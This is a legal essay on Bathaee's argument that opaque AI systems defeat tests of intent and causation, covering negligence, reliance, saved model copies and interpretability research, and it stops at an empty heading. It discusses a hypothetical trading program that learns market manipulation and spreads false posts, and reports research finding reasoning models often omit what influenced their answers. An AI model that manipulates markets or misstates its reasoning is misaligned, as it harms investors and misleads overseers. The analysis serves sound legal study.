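# Yavar Bathaee on AI black boxes and the failure of legal causation

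## Bathaee's article and the legal and technical ideas behind it

In the debate over artificial intelligence and law, a black box is a system whose decision process people cannot fully understand and whose outputs they cannot reliably predict. Yavar Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that American tests of intent and causation fail when such a system causes harm. Both depend on evidence about what people planned, knew, or could have foreseen. Bathaee reasoned that if even the maker of a system could not foresee what it would do, an injured person may be unable to prove a claim against anyone.

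Bathaee has a degree in computer science and engineering from the University of California, Davis, and a law degree from Fordham. He was an associate at Sullivan & Cromwell when the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the article, and is now a partner at his own firm, Bathaee Dunne. The firm's *Class Action Complaint*, filed in October 2025, accuses Microsoft of inflating ChatGPT prices through its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI with computing power. It is an antitrust case, so it does not test his theory.

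### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

Much of the causation argument concerns negligence, the claim an injured person brings against someone who was careless. Cecil Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), a study of how American courts should treat injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, lists the five elements a plaintiff must show: duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and injury.

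Suppose a café owner mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks his wrist. The owner owes customers reasonable care (duty), and a careful owner would have put out a sign (breach). The carelessness is a cause in fact of the fall because the customer would have stayed upright on a dry floor; it would not be if he had simply fainted. It is also a proximate cause, because a broken wrist is the sort of harm that makes an unmarked wet floor dangerous. The broken wrist is the injury. Now suppose the customer gets up unhurt, but the fall makes him leave ten minutes late and a falling branch hits him on the way home. The carelessness is still a cause in fact, because he would have missed the branch if the floor had been dry. It is not a proximate cause, because wet floors do not make falling branches more likely.

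Courts consider foreseeability at three of the five points: duty, breach and proximate cause. It doesn't matter to cause in fact, which concerns what would have happened regardless of what anyone expected. On duty, a judge asks whether the defendant should have had people like the plaintiff in mind. On breach, jurors weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the foreseeable harm against the burden of preventing it. Weston Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, gives Judge Learned Hand's usual shorthand for this test. A defendant is careless when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Foreseeability enters the formula through P. A sign costs the café owner next to nothing, so even a small chance of a broken wrist makes it careless not to put one up. On proximate cause, jurors ask whether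 the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless.

American judges have long disagreed about which of these stages should limit liability. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall, and the explosion injured a distant bystander, Helen Palsgraf. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. William Andrews, in dissent, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that foreseeability is a question of proximate cause, which a jury can decide by considering fairness and policy.

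The choice between treating foreseeability as part of duty or of proximate cause matters because duty is a question of law. A judge who finds the harm unforeseeable when deciding duty ends the case before a jury hears it. Abungu reports that most state courts still consider foreseeability at that stage, though Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do. Bathaee cites *Palsgraf* as the beginning of the modern law of proximate cause and treats foreseeability in negligence as part of proximate cause, as Andrews did in his dissent. In most states, a developer who argues that the harm was unforeseeable could therefore win earlier than Bathaee's account suggests.

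### Complexity and dimensionality

Bathaee confines his argument to programs that learn from data, and he explains how they differ from other programs by describing two ways to automate university admissions. One program follows a rule that a person wrote. It multiplies the test score by 10 and the grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the applicant's school, and admits the top tenth. The other program works out its own rule from the same figures and years of past decisions.

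Learning does not always produce a mystery. In another of his examples, a program predicts how fast a person can run a mile from a simple equation:

Predicted mile time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

The program goes through data on hundreds or thousands of runners and adjusts A, B and C until the errors in its predictions are as small as possible. No programmer chose those numbers, but anyone can read them afterwards and see, for example, that age has no effect on the prediction if C is zero.

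Bathaee identifies two sources of opacity, and the first is complexity. A deep neural network passes data through layers of small computing units called artificial neurons, and no single neuron holds a distinct part of the decision. Bathaee wrote of networks with thousands or hundreds of thousands of neurons; today's are far larger. A cluster of neurons may respond to something recognisable, such as an eye in a photograph, but much of what a network picks out looks like noise to a person. He compares a network's knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, because a rider can describe the process in detail but the description won't enable a beginner to ride. Abungu adds a further complication, polysemanticity, in which one neuron encodes several unrelated concepts. Researchers have worked out the computations inside small networks and made some progress with larger ones, but polysemanticity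 still hinders this work.

The second source is dimensionality, which Bathaee illustrates with the support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of program that sorts cases into classes by drawing a boundary between them. For example, if people's heights are plotted against their weights, the program can draw a line that separates the men from the women. When many lines would work, it picks the one with the widest margin on either side, since that line is likely to sort new people best. With a third variable, the line becomes a plane. With 17 variables, or 1,000, nobody can picture the boundary, and a common mathematical technique also allows it to curve.

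Dimensionality is the weaker of the two grounds, because a person can understand a boundary without being able to picture it. A straight boundary in 1,000 dimensions is still an equation with 1,000 weights, which are tedious to read but no different in kind from A, B and C. A curved boundary is harder to understand because the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. Bathaee makes this point in a footnote, where he observes that a slight change in any one feature may reverse the decision.

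### Strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee divides opaque AI systems into strong and weak black boxes. With a strong black box, nobody can tell how the system reached a decision, which information determined it, or how the inputs rank in importance, even by analysing its outputs afterwards. With a weak black box, an expert can probe the system and build a loose ranking of the inputs that matter, which allows limited and imprecise predictions of what the system will do. But the ranking may be little help in explaining a particular case. In Bathaee's example of a program that recommends criminal sentences, employment status might determine one defendant's sentence and make no difference to another's, depending on the other facts.

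Bathaee concedes in a footnote that both categories are idealisations and that a real system may show only some of these features. The concession deserves more prominence, because his bleakest conclusions about tracing a decision apply to strong black boxes. He calls proof nearly impossible in those cases but does not establish how many systems in use are of that kind.

### From intent to causation

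Bathaee discusses the technology first, then intent, then causation. He then rejects two remedies, compulsory transparency standards and blanket strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. He ends by proposing a sliding scale, on which the proof needed for liability would vary with how transparent and closely supervised the system is.

Bathaee sorts tests of intent into three kinds. Under an effect intent test, a court asks whether a person meant to bring about a forbidden result, such as a false market price. Under a basis intent test, it examines the reasons for a decision, such as a monopolist's business justification for refusing to deal with a rival. Under a gatekeeping intent test, a claim cannot go forward without a showing of intent. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) to people who challenge a neutral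 law for its unequal effect on a racial group.

Bathaee's main illustration is a trading program instructed only to make a profit. It learns to place orders and rapidly withdraw some of them, and to repost news articles on Twitter before and after its trades. A share price crashes, the program profits, and investors sue. The designer never instructed the program to manipulate anything and cannot explain what role the reposts play. Bathaee compares this with *United States v. Coscia* (2017), in which a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction for high-frequency "spoofing", which means placing orders to move the price while planning to cancel them. The programmer in that case could testify that the trader had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", but no programmer could give such testimony about a program that had found its own strategy in the data.

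Bathaee divides tests of causation into two groups. Conduct-regulating causation, chiefly proximate cause, sets how far liability extends so that people have reason to take sensible precautions. Conduct-nexus causation tests whether the unlawful conduct and the harm are connected at all, and his examples are reliance in fraud cases and standing to sue in federal court. He extends his argument about intent to causation by saying that proximate cause "essentially asks the same question" as effect intent, namely whether anyone could have foreseen the effect of the conduct.

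That step is too quick, because intent is harder to establish than foreseeability. Under the tort-law definition Bathaee quotes, intent requires that a person have the purpose of producing a result or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Foreseeability requires only that a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm. In the trading program example, Bathaee says that the designer's failure to forbid manipulative orders was probably negligence, which falls short of intent. But proximate cause is part of a negligence claim, so an argument that defeats a claim of intent does not by itself defeat one of negligence.

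### The responsibility gap and the earlier literature

Philosophers already used the term "responsibility gap" for the situation Bathaee feared, in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator morally and legally responsible for what the machine does. He argued that machines that learn upset this practice, because the manufacturer or operator is "in principle" unable to predict their future behaviour and so cannot fairly answer for it. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or else face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument as a matter of degree, in which the more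 complex the technology and the less people can control it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. That version is easier to defend, and it leaves room for a developer to be partly responsible.

Matthias applied his conclusion to both moral blame and legal liability. Bathaee's subject is liability, which courts and legislatures can impose even when nobody is to blame. For example, an employer pays for a crash that a delivery driver causes on the job, even if the employer chose and trained the driver with care. A gap in blame therefore leaves victims without compensation only where the law makes payment depend on fault.

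Other lawyers had reached this idea before Bathaee. Ryan Calo, in his 2015 article *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, used the word "emergence" for unpredictably useful behaviour in robots and observed that researchers pursue it as a goal. Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drew on Calo and added the example of C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. In a large study of breast cancer, C-Path's results showed that the tissue around the cancer cells predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical thought. Scherer pointed out that designers may not foresee such a finding, yet may have meant to build a system capable of surprising them.

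Scherer also worried that victims might have no way of obtaining compensation. What a system learns after it leaves its designers depends on experiences they can neither control nor predict, and a court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause, an intervening event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. Kowert thought this unlikely. On Kowert's reading, most courts no longer give superseding cause special treatment and simply ask whether the intervening event was foreseeable, so developers will more often share liability with others at fault than escape it altogether. Abungu counts Calo, Scherer and Kowert among those who echo Bathaee's reasoning. They share the premise that learning systems are unpredictable, but grouping them this way obscures that Kowert expected existing law to be adequate.

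Bathaee overstated the novelty of his article when he wrote that he knew of no attempt to address these problems in detail or to propose a broader solution. Two years earlier, in the same journal, Scherer had proposed a public agency to certify AI systems, with limited liability for the makers and operators of certified systems and strict liability for the rest. Bathaee's own contribution was to explain the opacity starting with how the algorithms work, and to extend the argument beyond accidents to securities, antitrust and constitutional law. He also distinguished the difficulty of foreseeing a harm from the difficulty of tracing its cause. An expert with a saved copy of a system may be able to work out afterwards which inputs led to a decision, but that does not show what the system's developer could have anticipated.

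## Does an unpredictable system make its harms unforeseeable?

Bathaee argues that the creator of a black box cannot predict what it will do, and that if the creator cannot, no reasonable person can either. Because proximate cause requires a harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, he concludes that the test can no longer encourage sensible precautions. A court that applied it anyway would draw what he calls "an arbitrary cutoff for liability", because the cutoff would no longer reflect anything the creator could have done differently.

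Bathaee supports the first premise by listing ways a learning system can surprise its maker. It may reach a counter-intuitive solution, find an obscure pattern in a huge amount of data, or act faster than any human could. As real-world evidence, he cites flash crashes, which are sudden falls in prices that trading programs make worse by reacting to one another. He says that most of these crashes were hard to predict and that their effect on prices was probably larger than anyone could have expected. He adds that people who use such programs may be unable to repay the losses they impose on others.

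Flash crashes are poor evidence for an argument about black boxes because, by Bathaee's own account, the programs mostly followed hard-coded rules that their programmers could read. The programs' speed and interactions made the results hard to predict, so a transparent program could do the same damage. After the first such crash, anyone who runs a fast trading program knows that another is possible, even if they cannot predict the day, the share or the size of the fall. Whether that makes the harm legally foreseeable depends on exactly what the law requires a person to foresee.

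### What the designer of the trading program had to foresee

Bathaee's trading program is a good test of this question, though he does not return to it when he discusses proximate cause. The program's only instruction is to make a profit, and its designer gives it live prices for thousands of shares, past prices, business news and a working Twitter account. Bathaee suggests the program may have learned that posts containing misinformation move prices most. It can measure a post's effect but cannot check whether the post is true. Investors who lost money in the crash accuse the designer of manipulating the market with phantom orders and of spreading false statements. The designer replies that he never expected the program to use Twitter that way.

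Nobody could have foreseen that the program would repost a particular false story at a particular moment. Its strategy of reposting market-moving news around its own trades is harder to call unforeseeable, because the designer supplied the account and set no limits on its use. Market manipulation in general was plainly foreseeable, since traders had already used programs for spoofing and false rumours are an old way to move a share price. A designer who rewards only profit should expect the program to find profitable strategies, including illegal ones.

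Bathaee partly concedes that the harm was foreseeable when he treats the failure to forbid manipulative orders as probable negligence, since omitting a precaution is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable. If the designer should have forbidden manipulation because it might hurt other investors, then investors hurt by it suffered the harm the precaution was meant to prevent. A jury could easily find proximate cause on those facts.

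The investors' fraud claim would probably fail even if the designer could have foreseen the manipulation, because it requires proof that he meant to deceive, or something close to it. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because American courts do not usually make people pay for carelessness that costs strangers money without injuring them or damaging their property. The investors may well go uncompensated, as Bathaee feared, but the cause would be these rules, not unforeseeability.

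### The kind of harm and the way it happened

Bathaee also describes a stricter test of foreseeability than the authority he cites for it. In a footnote he quotes Dan Dobbs's treatise *The Law of Torts*. Dobbs requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered, and he calls foreseeability "a kind of shorthand" for the idea that the defendant should have avoided that kind of harm by taking more care. On this view, a developer who cannot predict any of a system's outputs may still foresee enough to be liable.

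Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, explained the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. AlphaGo would have been unpredictable in a different sense if it had responded to a losing position by calling in a bomb threat. Similarly, a diagnostic program may go wrong for reasons no doctor can follow, but the patient still suffers the ordinary consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

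Ryan Calo imagined a harder case, in which a hybrid car experiments with ways to save fuel. It learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks, but not poisoning. Selbst considered this unrealistic for a car programmed only to drive, though he accepted that unforeseeable kinds of harm might become a problem with more general and autonomous systems. In 2020 he said that every AI product on the market had a limited purpose. By early 2026, Abungu writes, companies were offering agents that carry out long tasks by operating websites and desktop programs themselves. Such an agent can cause many more kinds of harm than a diagnostic program can. But Selbst also noted that, paradoxically, once people know a system could do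 anything at all, more of what it does may count as foreseeable, which helps plaintiffs.

Strange behaviour often causes ordinary harm. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, and Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. She offers this as proof that people cannot foresee what AI will do. No human shopkeeper would have bought the cubes, but wasting the owner's money on stock that won't sell is a predictable result of running a shop badly.

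Abungu reports two versions of the "kind of harm" objection. Maarten Herbosch argues that a court can still find negligence if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Gabriel Weil urges judges to take a broad view of foreseeability when they consider proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Weil is less confident than Herbosch about current law, and sees deep uncertainty over deliberate misuse and complex alignment failures, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, he complains that current law requires provable negligence. Even under a broad view of foreseeability, a victim must show that somebody was careless. Pinchas Huberman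 raises a related worry, that nobody may be able to trace the harm to a wrongful act by the designer, manufacturer or user.

Bathaee has some support from Abungu, who reports that most state courts expect jurors to look at the specific injury of the specific plaintiff, and that a claim can fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Selbst thought the law did not require the manner of harm to be foreseeable. If Abungu is right, a developer could admit that an injury was of a foreseeable kind and still escape liability because the system caused it in a bizarre way.

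However, courts found the harm foreseeable in two of the cases that Abungu cites. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine careening around a circular track, and it injured a passenger in a second crash. In *In re Guardian Casualty Co.* (1938), a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Abungu concludes that the rules on proximate cause do not put plaintiffs at a disadvantage.

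Whether a harm seems foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it, and no rule sets the level of generality. If a hospital's scheduling software delays an operation and the patient dies, the family's lawyer will say that a scheduling error killed a patient. The developer's lawyer will describe a rare interaction between the software and one hospital's data. Both descriptions are true, but only the first makes the death sound foreseeable. The cutoff for liability may be somewhat arbitrary, but that was true long before AI. Bathaee quotes Andrews, who wrote in his *Palsgraf* dissent that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point". Black boxes give defendants more strange chains of events to describe, but lawyers have always argued over how to describe the harm.

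Courts have less room for this argument when the injury is physical, because the ways a body can be hurt are limited and mostly familiar. A careless defendant must also pay for the full extent of a physical injury, however fragile the victim, so a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the harm was worse than expected. Novel financial harm is harder to classify. A court could describe it as "investors lose money", which is so general that every loss is foreseeable, or as "a learned pattern of reposting sets off a wave of automated selling", which is so specific that nobody would have foreseen it. Jurors may also sympathise less with traders, and Rane cites research in which people judged a harm more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child. Bathaee's argument is therefore more persuasive for financial markets, where he found many of his examples, than for physical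 injuries.

### Abungu's proposal for the duty stage

The description matters most at the duty stage, because a judge chooses it there and can end the case without a jury. Abungu therefore proposes changing duty and leaving proximate cause as it is. The change would apply when someone sues a developer over a personal injury caused by an agent that works with little or no human oversight.

The effect of Abungu's proposal would vary by state. In states such as Oregon, courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable, so the proposal would change nothing. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but may set it aside for policy reasons, which Abungu would allow only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. The proposal would change the most in states such as New York, where courts decide the question on the detailed facts of each case. A judge there would ask only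 whether the plaintiff suffered a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent.

In Abungu's hospital example, he thinks the developer could argue in a state such as New York that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling failure, and might win without a trial. Under his proposal, the case would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer was careless and whether the death was close enough to the risk it had created. He justifies this change by arguing that developers chose to build opaque systems and should not benefit from the opacity.

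Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to taking foreseeability out of duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that a wider duty might push developers towards more transparent designs. The first answer is better. Abungu's category covers almost any injury by an agent, so the duty stage would screen out very few cases, but a developer could still make all its factual arguments to the jury. The proposal would not help the investors in Bathaee's example, because it excludes purely financial loss.

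### Who can predict what a system will do

Bathaee's first two premises treat the creator as the person best placed to predict a system. He reasons that if even the creator cannot predict it, no one else can. That is reasonable for a single output, since a language model can give two different answers to the same question. But negligence cases rarely depend on predicting a single output, and users and developers are in very different positions.

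Users often cannot spot errors even as they happen. Selbst distinguishes systems that copy a human ability from systems that go beyond it. If a self-driving car hits something, anyone watching can see the mistake. Doctors, however, use diagnostic programs to find patterns they would miss, so they may be unable to tell a brilliant recommendation from a wrong one. Some errors will still be obvious. According to IBM documents that Selbst cites, the company's Watson system suggested giving a cancer patient with severe bleeding a drug that could make the bleeding worse, and a competent doctor should catch that. When an error is not obvious, no amount of care will reveal it. Selbst thinks courts must then hold the user liable for every such error or for none, and he doubts they will impose liability for all of them.

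Everyone knows that a diagnostic program will sometimes be wrong and that a wrong diagnosis can kill, so the harm is foreseeable. The patient's claim against the doctor fails at breach, because the doctor did nothing careless. This is a serious gap, but it is different from the one Bathaee describes.

Developers can find out much more. Rane argues that ordinary people misjudge AI because they assume that a system that talks like a person also understands the world like one. She describes an image classifier that seemed very good at recognising wolves until researchers found it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A user would be unlikely to guess that, but a developer who tested the program on pictures of wolves indoors would soon find out. Rane points out that the companies behind closed systems have the time, computing power and access to run such tests,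 but she says they have little incentive to investigate harmful behaviour thoroughly or to share what they learn.

Testing shows how often and in what ways a system fails, but not when it will fail next. That is usually enough for negligence. If tests show that a diagnostic program misses two tumours in every hundred, the developer cannot predict which patients will be harmed, but it has a good estimate of the probability of harm, P in Learned Hand's formula. It can then weigh the expected harm against the cost of a better program or a clearer warning. A carmaker that knows one brake in ten thousand will fail is in much the same position.

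The second premise needs a qualification because courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known at the time. A developer therefore cannot plead ignorance of a harm that reasonable testing would have revealed. If courts accepted that whatever surprised the creator would have surprised anyone, they would reward developers for not testing. Some harms would escape even careful testing, and Bathaee's argument holds for those, but negligence law has always left some accidents uncompensated because nobody was at fault.

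Rane would put more of the burden on developers. She wants courts to presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could well harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of its system's behaviour, submitting to independent tests and letting outsiders check the data. She expects this to reward openness, but it also gives developers a reason not to publish, because a list of failures is evidence that the developer foresaw them as well as evidence that it took care. Rane also overstates the secrecy of the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when she writes that they do not reveal any testing of how their systems could go wrong, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the shop experiment that she cites.

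*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a plaintiff can win without predicting or explaining what the software decided. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee should have paid attention and intervened. The jury partly accepted this argument, although Rane says they found it unconvincing. In August 2025 they put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

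The plaintiffs sued under Florida's product liability law, so the case is not a direct test of foreseeability in negligence. Still, they did not need to explain why the software failed to stop the car. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them watching the road, and exaggerated what the system could do. The danger was that a driver would trust the system and look away, which a carmaker can foresee without predicting what the software will do. Selbst had described the same problem five years earlier, writing that people are bad at watching a machine do a task and then taking over in an emergency. He thought the law would have to either demand extraordinary attention from drivers or accept that an ordinary driver cannot provide it.

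## Does an untraceable decision break the link between people and harm?

Bathaee's other causation argument is about what a plaintiff can prove after a harm, rather than whether the harm was foreseeable. A carmaker may foresee that its software will sometimes miss an obstacle, yet be unable to explain why the software missed a particular one.

Bathaee makes this argument about conduct-nexus causation, and he works through one example of reliance and one of standing.

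### Reliance and standing

A fraud victim must usually prove reliance, meaning that they acted on the lie. Bathaee imagines a large investor that lets a black-box program choose which privately traded securities to buy. One of the companies it buys into has lied about an important research project that is a sham. The investor can show that its program received data that depended on the project, such as the company's research spending, but the program may have given that data no weight. If a human fund manager had made the purchase, lawyers could have questioned her and read her emails. Bathaee thinks reliance would be nearly impossible to prove with a strong black box. With a weak one, the investor might show that the information ranked high among the program's inputs, but the company could reply that this does not prove the information decided the purchase.

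The example has to involve private securities because, since *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that people who buy at the market price on public markets rely on companies' public statements. The investor also chose the program and could have kept better records, unlike a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

His other example concerns standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must have an injury "fairly traceable" to the conduct they are challenging. Suppose a federal agency uses a strong black box to allocate oil drilling rights on public land and issues a regulation based on the result. A neighbour then sues the agency over damage to their property. Bathaee says the neighbour must trace the damage to a regulation that rests on an opaque weighing of many variables. Courts often examine standing before the parties exchange any evidence, so no expert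 will have studied the program by then.

This example is much weaker, because the neighbour does not need to know why the program picked that plot. The agency's regulation let the oil company drill, and the drilling did the damage. Bathaee traces the standing rule to a 1976 case in which poor patients challenged a tax ruling on hospitals that gave them only emergency care. It was unclear whether those hospitals would have behaved any differently without the ruling. There is little such doubt here, because an oil company cannot lawfully drill on federal land without permission. The program's reasons would matter more if the neighbour complained of a flaw in how the agency reached its decision, but the Supreme Court has been lenient even then. In a footnote to *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which Bathaee cites, the Court said that someone living beside the site of a planned dam can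 challenge the lack of an environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam.

Reliance is the better example because the law there really does ask what moved the decision-maker.

### What a saved copy can prove

Bathaee thinks the investor's best hope is a snapshot, a saved copy of the program from the day of the purchase. An expert could give the copy altered data and see whether its decision changes. He is less hopeful about the traditional way of relaxing the reliance requirement, making the defendant disprove reliance. In a footnote, he says this only shifts the same problem to the defendant. In his example, the problem would be worse, because the company that lied never had access to the investor's program.

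The footnote is less convincing when the defendant built or ran the system. A developer has saved copies of the system, test results and engineers, so it can answer questions that an injured patient cannot. If nobody can answer them, the burden of proof still determines who bears the loss. Elsewhere in the article, Bathaee himself would shift that burden when the law requires reasons for a decision, so that whoever relies on an autonomous black box must prove the decision was justified.

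An expert can also prove more from a snapshot than Bathaee allows. The expert can replace the false research figures with the true ones, change nothing else and run the copy again. If the program no longer buys, the lie was a cause in fact of the purchase, whatever happened inside the network. Bathaee defines a strong black box as one that reveals nothing even under this kind of test, so his conclusion about it is true by definition. But a neural network that an expert can rerun doesn't meet that definition, at least when the dispute is about one input and one decision.

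An expert can't rerun a decision if nobody kept a copy of the version of the program that made it. Some programs keep learning after release, and if a firm rents a model over the internet, the supplier may have since replaced it. The expert also needs the original data, instructions and settings.

The test still works when a program's outputs are partly random, as with many language models, but the expert has to run each version many times. Suppose the program buys in 80 of 100 runs with the false figures and in 30 of 100 with the true ones. At most 30 of those 80 purchases would have happened anyway, so at least 50 depended on the lie. The probability that the lie caused the actual purchase is at least 50/80, or 62.5%, which is above the 50% threshold for a civil claim.

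A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the random choice switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times under this condition and got 80 different answers. The arithmetic varied slightly with how many other requests the server was processing. After they rewrote the code responsible, all 1,000 answers matched.

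Inputs can also interact. If the company lied about its patents as well, and either lie alone would have been enough, correcting one at a time doesn't change the program's decision, and the test wrongly indicates that neither lie caused it. The expert has to correct them together. Courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, and they generally treat both fires as causes. Altered data may also be unrealistic. If the expert corrects the research figures but leaves in a profit forecast that assumes the project will succeed, the program is evaluating accounts that no real company would publish.

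Negligence raises a further problem that Bathaee's two examples leave out. A patient whose tumour a program missed must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. That carelessness is rarely in the program's inputs, so an expert usually can't test its effect by changing them. If the developer trained the program on too few scans, the expert would have to train another version on more scans and see whether it finds the tumour. That is expensive for a large model, and two training runs on the same data can produce different programs. The patient's task is easier if the developer should have warned doctors about a known weakness, because the court then needs to know only what the doctor would have done with the warning.

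### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can now trace some decisions inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) mapped steps in the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced that step with its California equivalent, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the step helped cause the answer. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

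Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the testimony that Bathaee said a black box could not give. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how far to trust this reasoning. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Rerunning the questions revealed an influence that the written reasoning usually omitted, so a court should give more weight to a rerun than to the written reasoning.

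Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, hopes that AI itself will help courts identify causes. He notes that observational data shows only correlation. Crime rises with ice cream sales, for example, because warm weather increases both. Scientists usually settle such questions with randomised trials, but these are expensive, and it is unethical to expose people to a suspected poison. As an alternative, he describes causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and equations give the size of each effect. With a good diagram and enough data, researchers can estimate what a trial would have found. Wagner thinks software may soon be able to build and test these diagrams with little help.

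He still considers human oversight indispensable, because a diagram depends on what its makers already believe about causes, and a variable missing from the data may explain the whole pattern. He also leaves out proximate cause, and expects most of the progress to be on whether a type of product tends to cause a type of harm. That would help show that a hospital's scheduling software raises death rates, but it would help less in proving that the software caused a particular patient's death. Such progress also adds little to the investor's case, because an expert with a saved copy can run the experiment cheaply and without endangering anyone.

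### The people behind an opaque system

Even when nobody can trace how software reached a decision, people designed, trained and deployed the system. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, argue that a black box is the result of human decisions, which they call abstraction choices. Programmers manage complexity by defining a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, so that its users can ignore the rest. These definitions also imply who is responsible for what. A bad grind is the manufacturer's fault if a coffee machine grinds its own beans, but the user's problem if the machine takes ground coffee.

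Selbst and colleagues apply this to a doctor whose software wrongly classifies a tumour as harmless. The developer trained it on evenly lit images, and the doctor's image had a bright light in it. If the developer had specified evenly lit images, the doctor would have been responsible for the lighting. The developer specified only "images", so the doctor can say she had no reason to worry about it. Selbst and colleagues do not want a court to accept that division of responsibility just because the developer's specification implies it. They want it to ask, for instance, whether hospitals could take better pictures more cheaply than the developer could allow for every kind of light. They accept that it may find neither side at fault.

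A court can ask this without understanding the network. In an earlier version of *The Legal Construction of Black Boxes*, Kumar, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2021) suggested that experts compare the developer's choices with standard practice, or that users justify buying a system off the shelf. But judges may be reluctant to examine such choices. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges use a secret risk-scoring program in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court did not examine how the program's makers had designed it.

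The argument works better for what developers leave unspecified than for what they cannot explain. Bathaee is mostly concerned with what they cannot explain, since a developer could publish every detail of a neural network and still not know why it misread a scan. He would probably add that good performance requires some opacity, because he says that a rule requiring transparency could force designers to use a smaller, simpler network that performs worse. A hospital might sensibly prefer an opaque program that misses two tumours in a hundred to a transparent one that misses five. That is a reason to call the choice careful, but it does not show that the choice was unconnected to the harm.

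Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks talk of autonomous machines hides the real difficulty. In her view, humans still have control, but it is spread among the many people who supply data, design models, build products and use them. A court has to work out whose act or omission mattered, which is an old problem in tort law.

She describes two existing ways of handling uncertain causation. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a defendant pays in full if it more likely than not caused the loss. Under proportional liability, each defendant pays according to the probability that it was the cause. Suppose a faulty diagnosis came from one of three companies, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The patient gets nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, because no company passes 50%, but under proportional liability the companies pay 40%, 35%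 and 25% of the damages. American courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women harmed by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market share when the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken.

Proportional liability needs believable probabilities, and Kim accepts that these depend on proper records of training and operation, and on access to those records. But she dismisses opacity too quickly when she argues that machine learning is deterministic, giving the same output whenever every relevant condition is the same. The Thinking Machines result supports her in principle, though it also shows how hard it can be to reproduce every condition. Even a repeatable calculation can be too complicated for anyone to follow.

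### Rules that make proof easier

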